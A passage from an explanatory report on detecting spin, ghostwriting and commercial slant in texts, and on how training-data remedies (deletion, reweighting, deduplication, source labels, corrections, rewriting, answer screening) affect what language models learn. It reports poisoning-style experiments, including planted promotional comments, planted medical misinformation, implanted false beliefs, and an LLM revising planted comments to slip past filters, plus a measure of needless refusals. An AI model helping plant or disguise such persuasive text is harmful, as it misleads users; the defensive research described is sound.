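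In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) looked for spin by asking OpenAI's o1 model whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary end point, the main outcome it was designed to test. The model answered once from the abstract's conclusions alone and once from the title and full abstract. If it judged a failed trial successful from the conclusions but not from the full abstract, the conclusions might contain spin.

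This happened in ten trials. In six, the conclusions did not mention the primary end point. In one, they emphasized an improvement in a subgroup, and in another, they mixed primary and secondary results without distinguishing them. The other two were false alarms, because the conclusions clearly named the better treatment and the model mistook the control treatment for the one under test. The researchers recommend the method as an aid to editors and reviewers, and advise against full automation. It can also miss spin, since a strong model may infer from a misleading conclusion that the trial failed.

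An abstract can match the trial's data and still hide a change in which outcomes the researchers planned to measure. An investigator can look for such changes by comparing the results with the trial's registration, a public record of the planned outcomes. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare early and later registry entries for 150 trials. The models found 97 percent of the changed outcomes, and 95 percent of the changes they reported were real. This cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

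However, a changed outcome is weak evidence of deception. About two-thirds of the planned outcomes changed in some way, often because researchers later described them more completely. About a fifth disappeared from the latest entry. This is more worrying, but researchers can have good reasons for it too.

Ying and colleagues compared registry entries with one another. Comparing a registration with a journal article is harder because authors often describe the same outcome in different words. In an example from Ajdovec and colleagues, the planned outcome was log HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, and the reported outcome was "glycaemic control", which counts as a match. A plan to measure blood pressure does not match a report of systolic pressure alone.

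The best combination of small open models in that study judged 90 percent of 2,496 pairs correctly, but calling every pair different would have been right 79 percent of the time. The combination recognized 79 percent of the genuine matches, and 76 percent of the pairs it called matches were correct. These models had at most 8 billion weights and are now old, so current ones may do better. *RegCheck* (2026) describes another tool that uses language models to help people compare registrations with papers, which is slow work by hand.

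Outcome switching can also be so rare that most flagged papers are false alarms. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* found only 2.7 percent of cases in which the registered primary outcome was not the primary outcome in the publication. In such a collection, the hypothetical detector with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false alarm rate would be wrong about two-thirds of the papers it flagged.

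All these comparisons need a trial, and a review has no registered outcome to check. To find slant in a review, an investigator would have to search for all the relevant studies, see which ones the authors left out, and judge whether the omissions were justified.

### Who paid for the text

Provenance is the only one of these signals that can directly connect a text to a company. Funding and conflict-of-interest statements are the easiest place to start, because a program can search a collection of papers for company names. But a statement can be incomplete, like the one in Wyeth's breast health supplement. Websites also tend to omit these statements when they quote or summarize a paper.

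Payment databases can reveal ties that authors don't disclose. The US government's Open Payments database lists payments that drug and device companies have made to doctors and teaching hospitals since 2013. A payment shows a relationship, but it doesn't show that the company influenced a particular article. The database would have been little help with Wyeth's campaign, which was largely over by 2013 and may not have involved payments to the academics.

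Retraction notices sometimes describe a company's role in a paper, as the notice for the glyphosate review did, but that notice came 25 years after publication. Journals also retract papers for many reasons unrelated to marketing, such as honest errors or invented data, so an investigator has to read the reason for each retraction before counting the paper as commercial.

Court archives cover only a few products, but an investigator can use them to find leads on others. If a communications firm appears in one company's files, the firm's other publications are worth checking, though working with the firm does not prove that an author signed someone else's text.

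For ordinary web pages, the investigator can check who owns the domain. A site that appears to belong to a patient group may name a drug company in its registration record or legal notice. But owners can conceal their identity with a privacy service or register the site through an agency, and a domain can be sold after a crawler has copied its pages. A list of company domains also misses copies on other sites, where most of the matches for Chinese state media text appeared.

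If none of these sources mentions a company, the investigator should record the origin as unknown rather than independent. Otherwise, the best-hidden ghostwritten papers would be counted among the independent controls and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Investigators can also use the court archives to test whether a detector recognizes commercial influence or only a subject or writing style. They could take 50 reviews documented as ghostwritten and 50 matched independent ones, remove the names and funding statements, and run the detector on both groups. If it flagged 45 of the ghostwritten reviews and 40 of the independent ones, its recall would be 90 percent, but a flag would multiply the odds of ghostwriting by only 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1.

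## Filtering, reweighting, labelling or answering persuasive text

Once a search or a detector has flagged documents as persuasive, a developer can delete them, give them less weight in training, label them, add text that answers them, or rewrite them. The developer can also leave the corpus alone and check the finished model's answers. No published study appears to have tried any of these remedies on a real company's marketing. The closest substitute is the invented brand praise that Graf and colleagues planted in training data. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments on toxic text, false facts or dangerous knowledge.

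### Removing documents

Deletion works best when the developer knows exactly which documents to delete. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The bad advice caused the model to give malicious answers to 18.7 percent of test questions on other subjects. Rosser and Lee then tried several ways of removing 6,000 examples and trained again.

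| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| A language model that read each example | 97% | 0% |
| The known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

Court files give the Wyeth papers this kind of source label, but the label doesn't extend to their copies and paraphrases.

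Deletion was much less effective against habits that had no single source. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 ordinary assistant examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the 10 percent of examples most closely linked to a habit usually reduced it no more than deleting a random 10 percent. Targeted deletion clearly reduced only one habit, refusing harmful requests. The researchers suspect that the model already had most of these habits before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. If a slant towards medication forms in pretraining, deleting fine-tuning examples may not remove it. The experiment used a shortened version of fine-tuning, so the full process could give a different result.

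Filtering the pretraining data can have a lasting effect. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered dangerous biology out of models' pretraining text, then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of papers about biological risks. The models improved on a test of dangerous knowledge, but still did noticeably worse than models trained without the filter. Such knowledge is probably concentrated in a small technical literature, though, whereas the serotonin explanation is spread across many kinds of text. A filter would have to remove far more text to have the same effect on the serotonin explanation.

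The strongest objection to removal is that it discards evidence, because companies run many of the trials that show whether their drugs work. If a drug has had 20 trials of equal size and its manufacturer paid for 16, a rule against company-funded text leaves four, and the margin of error around the drug's estimated effect grows by a factor of √(20/4), or about 2.2.

A study's funding predicts the slant of its conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those with no industry funding to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. But a developer who distrusts a paper's conclusions may still want its measurements. The reanalysis of Study 329, for example, depended on the manufacturer's data.

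Heavy filtering also leaves less text to train on. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which unfiltered text became the better choice once the developers had used up the filtered text and had to repeat it.

### Making documents count for less

Reweighting keeps the flagged documents but reduces their influence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the weighted training loss as

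L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ),

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on document i. The weight wᵢ is α for a flagged document and 1 for any other. Setting α to 0 deletes the flagged documents, and setting it to 0.1 makes each of them count a tenth as much. A developer can get nearly the same result by sampling the flagged documents a tenth as often.

As an example, suppose that 1,000 documents of equal length discuss a drug, and 900 of them carry the company's message. With α at 0.1, the message's share of the weight falls from 90 percent to

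(0.1 × 900) / (0.1 × 900 + 100) = 90 / 190 ≈ 47 percent.

The model can still learn any fact that appears only in the company's documents. But the result depends on finding nearly all of those documents. If the search flags only 600 of the 900, the message still has 360 of the 460 units of weight, or 78 percent.

Reducing marketing text's share of the training weight may not reduce its influence on the model's answers proportionally. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, models repeated a falsehood far less often when it made up half of the passages on a subject instead of 90 percent. If marketing text behaved the same way, reducing its share of the weight to 47 percent would help a good deal. It would help much less if the number of documents mattered more than their share. On the invented curve for paraphrases used earlier, where the first few have most of the effect, reducing 900 documents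 to the equivalent of 90 lowers the rate of repetition only from 79.7 to 76.8 percent.

Developers already reweight whole classes of text, though they do it to raise benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of web formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for two tests of knowledge and common sense. They then trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on that mixture.

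| Format | Share of the original corpus | Share of the predicted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5.3% |
| News from organizations, including press releases | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% |

The new mixture raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6 to 53.4. It would suit a developer who wanted fewer press releases, but it also increases academic writing more than sixfold, which would probably bring in more ghostwritten reviews. The researchers did not test whether the new mixture changed how often the model repeated sales claims.

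Graf and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that downweights or flags pages where anyone can comment without an account. About 23 percent of the pages with comments that they examined allowed this. They also suggest treating comments separately from the main text and comparing successive crawls of a page to detect new comments. These measures target planted comments and would not affect press releases or journal articles. Graf and colleagues did not test these measures.

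### Why deduplication leaves paraphrases

Deduplication is the easiest remedy because most developers already do it, and it works well on exact copies. *Merlin* (2026), a paper about duplicate text, reports that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold in earlier work. Exact duplicates made up 18.6 percent of a news corpus in that work, compared with 6.7 percent of a general web corpus, so a widely reprinted press release is a good target for deduplication.

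The usual methods fail when text has small edits. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token passages into books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. Each passage appeared ten times, either word for word or with some tokens changed in each copy. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from similar ones it had not been trained on, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

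| Passages in the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |

Many pipelines remove only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Four changes spread evenly through a 100-token passage are enough to escape removal, and they hardly reduce how much the model memorizes. The experiment that tested this used passages that were meaningless to the model's users, so it measured memory for wording rather than belief in a claim.

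In the brand experiment, Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication step to their simulated pipeline. It did not change how many of the planted promotional comments survived, as one would expect when each comment sits on a different page.

Some developers also delete documents whose embeddings are very similar, which would catch more paraphrases. But this method could delete a rebuttal as a copy of the advertisement it answers and keep only the advertisement.

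### Labelling the source

A developer can attach information about the source to each document, a method called metadata conditioning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes the usual recipe. For the first 90 percent of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". For the last 10 percent the developer leaves the line out, so that the finished model also works without it. During the first stage the loss for a document becomes

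L = − Σ log p(w_t | label, w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

The model can then learn that certain sentences are likely after a particular label, without making them equally likely elsewhere. With funding labels, it might learn that "progestins are not responsible for breast cancer" tends to follow the name of a hormone manufacturer. Source-aware training gives each document an identifier and also teaches the model to cite it, which could show a user that a claim came from a company's paper.

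So far, researchers have mostly tested labels as a way to save computing time. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for topic, format or educational quality did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more detailed quality scores did, but coarse ones did not. A simple "commercial" or "independent" label may therefore be too coarse to help, and naming the funder and the firm that wrote the text might work better. This is a guess, because neither paper tested whether models trusted labelled text less.

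Experiments with prompts suggest that models use information about sources unevenly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. A company that places the same message on many sites would benefit from this weakness.

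*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer and a statement of how often that predictor was right. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer, even when the prompt said the predictor was right only 25 percent of the time, which is chance, or never. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the Learn2Discern test separates two possible failures: misjudging how reliable a source is, which is the only one a funding label can address, and judging it correctly but not acting on that judgment.

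### What happens to a warning in training

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against simple labels. They invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that presented each claim as true. They then added different kinds of warning to the documents and fine-tuned a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on them. To test the model, they asked it 50 varied questions about each claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

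| Training documents | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| No warning | 92.4% |
| Long statements before and after the text that it is false | 88.6% |
| Warnings that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Text that denies the claim in the same sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the belief rate was only 15.3 percent. The model could evidently interpret the warnings, but training on the same documents still taught it the claim. A smaller model also came to believe the claim after training on documents that called it fiction or gave it a 3 percent chance of being true.

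If the result extends to pretraining, which is uncertain, a "Sponsored" label or a retraction banner above an unchanged article will do very little. Readers of the researchers' summary pointed out that models trained on the Harry Potter novels don't treat Harry Potter as real. One of the researchers replied that many other documents plainly describe the character as fictional, which makes the effects hard to separate. Metadata conditioning also differs from these warnings because every document has a label from the start, which gives the model more chance to learn what the labels mean. Mayne and colleagues tried teaching the meaning of labels on a small scale, with mixed or negative results.

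### Adding an answer

The table suggests that a correction should deny the claim directly. "This paper has been retracted" only warns about a document, and a model may still learn the document's claim. "Paroxetine worked no better than placebo in Study 329" denies the claim itself, so a model that learns to predict the sentence also learns the denial. Developers should therefore add reanalyses and independent reviews that state their findings directly, in addition to any notice attached to the original.

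A small informal experiment supports using a named expert to deny false claims. *gabeorosan's Shortform* reports that a bare statement that a document was false had little effect in fine-tuning, while a credible expert's denial of about the same length significantly reduced the model's belief in the document. Crediting the text to a known fiction author also reduced belief, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that models learned claims labelled as fiction. The experiment needs a proper replication.

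Retraction notices are a natural test of labelling, and the early signs are poor. In the discussion of their paper, Mayne and colleagues describe rough checks in which a model repeated a retracted paper's finding when asked about the subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. They caution that earlier copies without the notice, and other articles about the paper, could explain the result.

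Documents that answer persuasive text also need enough weight to balance it. In the example of 1,000 documents, a developer who left the 900 persuasive ones at full weight would need to add 800 opposing documents to the existing 100. If the 900 were downweighted tenfold, the existing 100 would be enough. One of the *Negation Neglect* researchers recalled that an even mixture of supporting documents and in-sentence denials reduced belief in the most far-fetched claims to nearly zero. The effect would probably be weaker for marketing. In the main experiment, warnings with corrections left more belief in the more plausible claims, and "low serotonin causes depression" is far more plausible than Ed Sheeran winning a sprint.

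### Rewriting compared with deleting

Luo and colleagues used influence functions to find the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples most closely connected with abstention, which means declining to answer when nobody knows the answer. They then compared deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and replacing their answers with ones that either abstained or didn't abstain.

In four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers both raised and lowered abstention as intended, usually by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The researchers then repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests in one model. The table gives that model's score on one test of such requests. When trained on unchanged data, it scored 0.792.

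| Change to the examples | Examples that influence functions ranked as supporting refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Rewriting had by far the largest effects, but the last row shows that choosing the examples carefully made almost no difference when the new answers were harmful. Models trained on answers rewritten as refusals also did worse on a test for needless refusals, where the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

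Rosser and Lee had less success with a simpler change. They removed all the bold formatting from their fine-tuning examples, but the model used bold just as often. A reader's comment on their post describes a quick replication in which removing bold from the right examples did help, so the results may differ because the two experiments changed different data.

Rewriting suits fine-tuning examples, because a developer can replace a sales pitch with an even-handed comparison. It is harder to justify for a journal article. A rewritten version of Eden's paper on progestins would no longer record what Eden argued, and the model might attribute the new conclusion to Eden. Luo and colleagues say their method works most naturally for behaviours with a clear opposite. Refusing has a clear opposite, but slanted emphasis may not.

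### Checking answers after training

If changing the corpus is too expensive or too late, a developer can screen what the model writes. Alber and colleagues, whose experiments showed that a small dose of vaccine misinformation could harm a medical model, also tested such a screen. Their program compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines recall R and precision P, the share of flagged content that really was harmful:

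F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for P gives about 80 percent, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

The researchers tested the screen on planted medical misinformation. It should also catch a marketing claim that contradicts the database, such as a claim that a drug treats a disease it doesn't treat. A slanted answer made up of true statements would probably pass. The database also has to be right. If its compilers relied on papers from a publication plan, the screen could let the company's message through.

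Asking a model to judge its own sources has helped very little so far. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, reports a preliminary test in which a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### When attribution is worth its cost

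A developer could in principle use influence functions to decide which documents to downweight. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should guide pretraining, provided that it reveals a general property of useful or harmful text and that a filter based on this property outperforms less compute-intensive methods on new data with the same total compute. That total includes the compute used to discover the property, so the competing methods should be allowed to use the same amount to train on more text or try more data mixtures. If attribution does not outperform them, Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails.

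They present no new experiments but describe an earlier one by Coalson and others that shows both the weakness and the promise of attribution. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on a small model's toxic language reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33 percent and clearly damaged the model's general ability. The high-scoring documents contained a mixture of toxic passages, odd words in harmless text and shared function words. When the researchers instead penalized about 2 percent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, in models with up to a billion weights. Nobody has checked whether a cheap toxicity classifier would have done as well for the same money.

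For marketing, the alternatives that take less computing time are a list of known documents, a phrase search and a language model that reads each page. In Rosser and Lee's test, the language model easily beat influence functions, which took the most computing time of the methods they tried. When a campaign is documented, it therefore makes sense to begin with the documents. Attribution may be worth the computing time when the obvious texts are gone and the trained model still repeats the message, because it can point to sources that nobody thought to search for.

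### Who decides what counts as interested

Each of these remedies needs a rule for choosing the texts, and parties other than companies also gain from being believed. Lawyers suing a manufacturer benefit if the public thinks its product is dangerous. Advocacy groups raise money for causes, and governments defend their policies. The critics in this field also have interests. For example, Fugh-Berman and two members of the team that reanalysed Study 329 had worked for people suing the manufacturers.

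One argument for treating companies differently is that they have more money and often control the data. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a version of this case, arguing that industries facing regulation have repeatedly promoted biased science to cast doubt on risks. The Wyeth files support the point about money, since few patient groups could pay for a publication campaign as large as Wyeth's.

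The opposing position is that filtering only one side of a dispute is itself persuasion. If a developer removed every text tied to Monsanto but kept the websites of law firms recruiting plaintiffs, the model would learn about glyphosate mainly from the company's opponents. Its answers might be less accurate, since most regulators do not consider glyphosate a likely cause of cancer. A rule against company funding would also remove reports of manufacturers' vaccine trials, leaving less evidence in the training data against false claims about vaccine injuries.

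Broad categories are not enough to decide which sources to cut or distrust. Wettig and colleagues' category for organizational news includes both companies and governments, so the mixture that cuts drug company announcements cuts public health warnings by the same proportion. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which checks whether models ignore dubious sources, sorts sources into three levels of trustworthiness but acknowledges that trustworthiness is "subjective and context-dependent".

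The people who build the filters are not neutral either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that an article on AI policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. An AI company that sells advertising, or makes its own products, has a reason to classify some persuasive text leniently.

### Publishing the rule and testing both sides

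No classifier will satisfy everyone in a controversy, but outsiders can check a published rule. The developer should release its definition of an interested party, the evidence required to identify one, the weight given to that party's texts and a list of the affected documents. The rule should depend on recorded facts, such as payment for a text or an undisclosed author, and apply equally to a plaintiffs' expert and a company's consultant. If one side has published far more undisclosed paid text, a fair rule will flag more of that side's documents.

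Marketers may read the rule and write around it. Graf and colleagues tested a similar kind of evasion by having GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive. However, those filters judged whole pages for language and quality. A published rule about funding would be easier to evade because marketers could hide the payment. The developer could reduce that risk by publishing the full rule but keeping a few detection methods private, though outsiders could then check less of the process.

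Testing should cover the model's answers as well as the list of documents. Questions about a drug should include both true and false claims that favour the company, and both kinds that favour its critics. With hormone therapy, for example, a remedy should make the model less likely to say that the pills prevent heart disease, without making it deny that they protect bone or making it more likely to exaggerate the risks. If accuracy improves on only one side, or falls on the other, the developer has shifted the slant instead of reducing it.

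Combining several remedies will often work better than using one alone, and the right combination depends on the text. The table gives a starting point for common cases, based on evidence mostly from other subjects.

| What the corpus or model contains | What to try first | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copies of a press release | Deduplicate | Memorization of general web text, summarized in *Merlin* |
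| Many rewordings of one message and few independent texts | Downweight the message and add independent texts | Weights for web formats, judged on benchmarks by Wettig and colleagues |
| A paper with documented ghostwriting and a conclusion its data don't support | Remove it and add a reanalysis that states the result directly | Removal of bad financial advice by Rosser and Lee; denials of invented facts by Mayne and colleagues |
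| A company-funded trial with usable data | Keep it, name the funder and add independent analyses | Web addresses as labels, to speed up training, in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* |
| Praise planted in comment sections | Separate comments from the page, then filter or downweight them | Nothing yet; Graf and colleagues proposed it |
| Fine-tuning answers that push a product | Rewrite them as balanced comparisons | Abstention and refusal, by Luo and colleagues |
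| Persuasive text of unknown origin | Keep its weight, record the origin as unknown and check its claims | Nothing specific |
| A finished model that repeats a false medical claim | Screen its answers | Planted medical misinformation, by Alber and colleagues |
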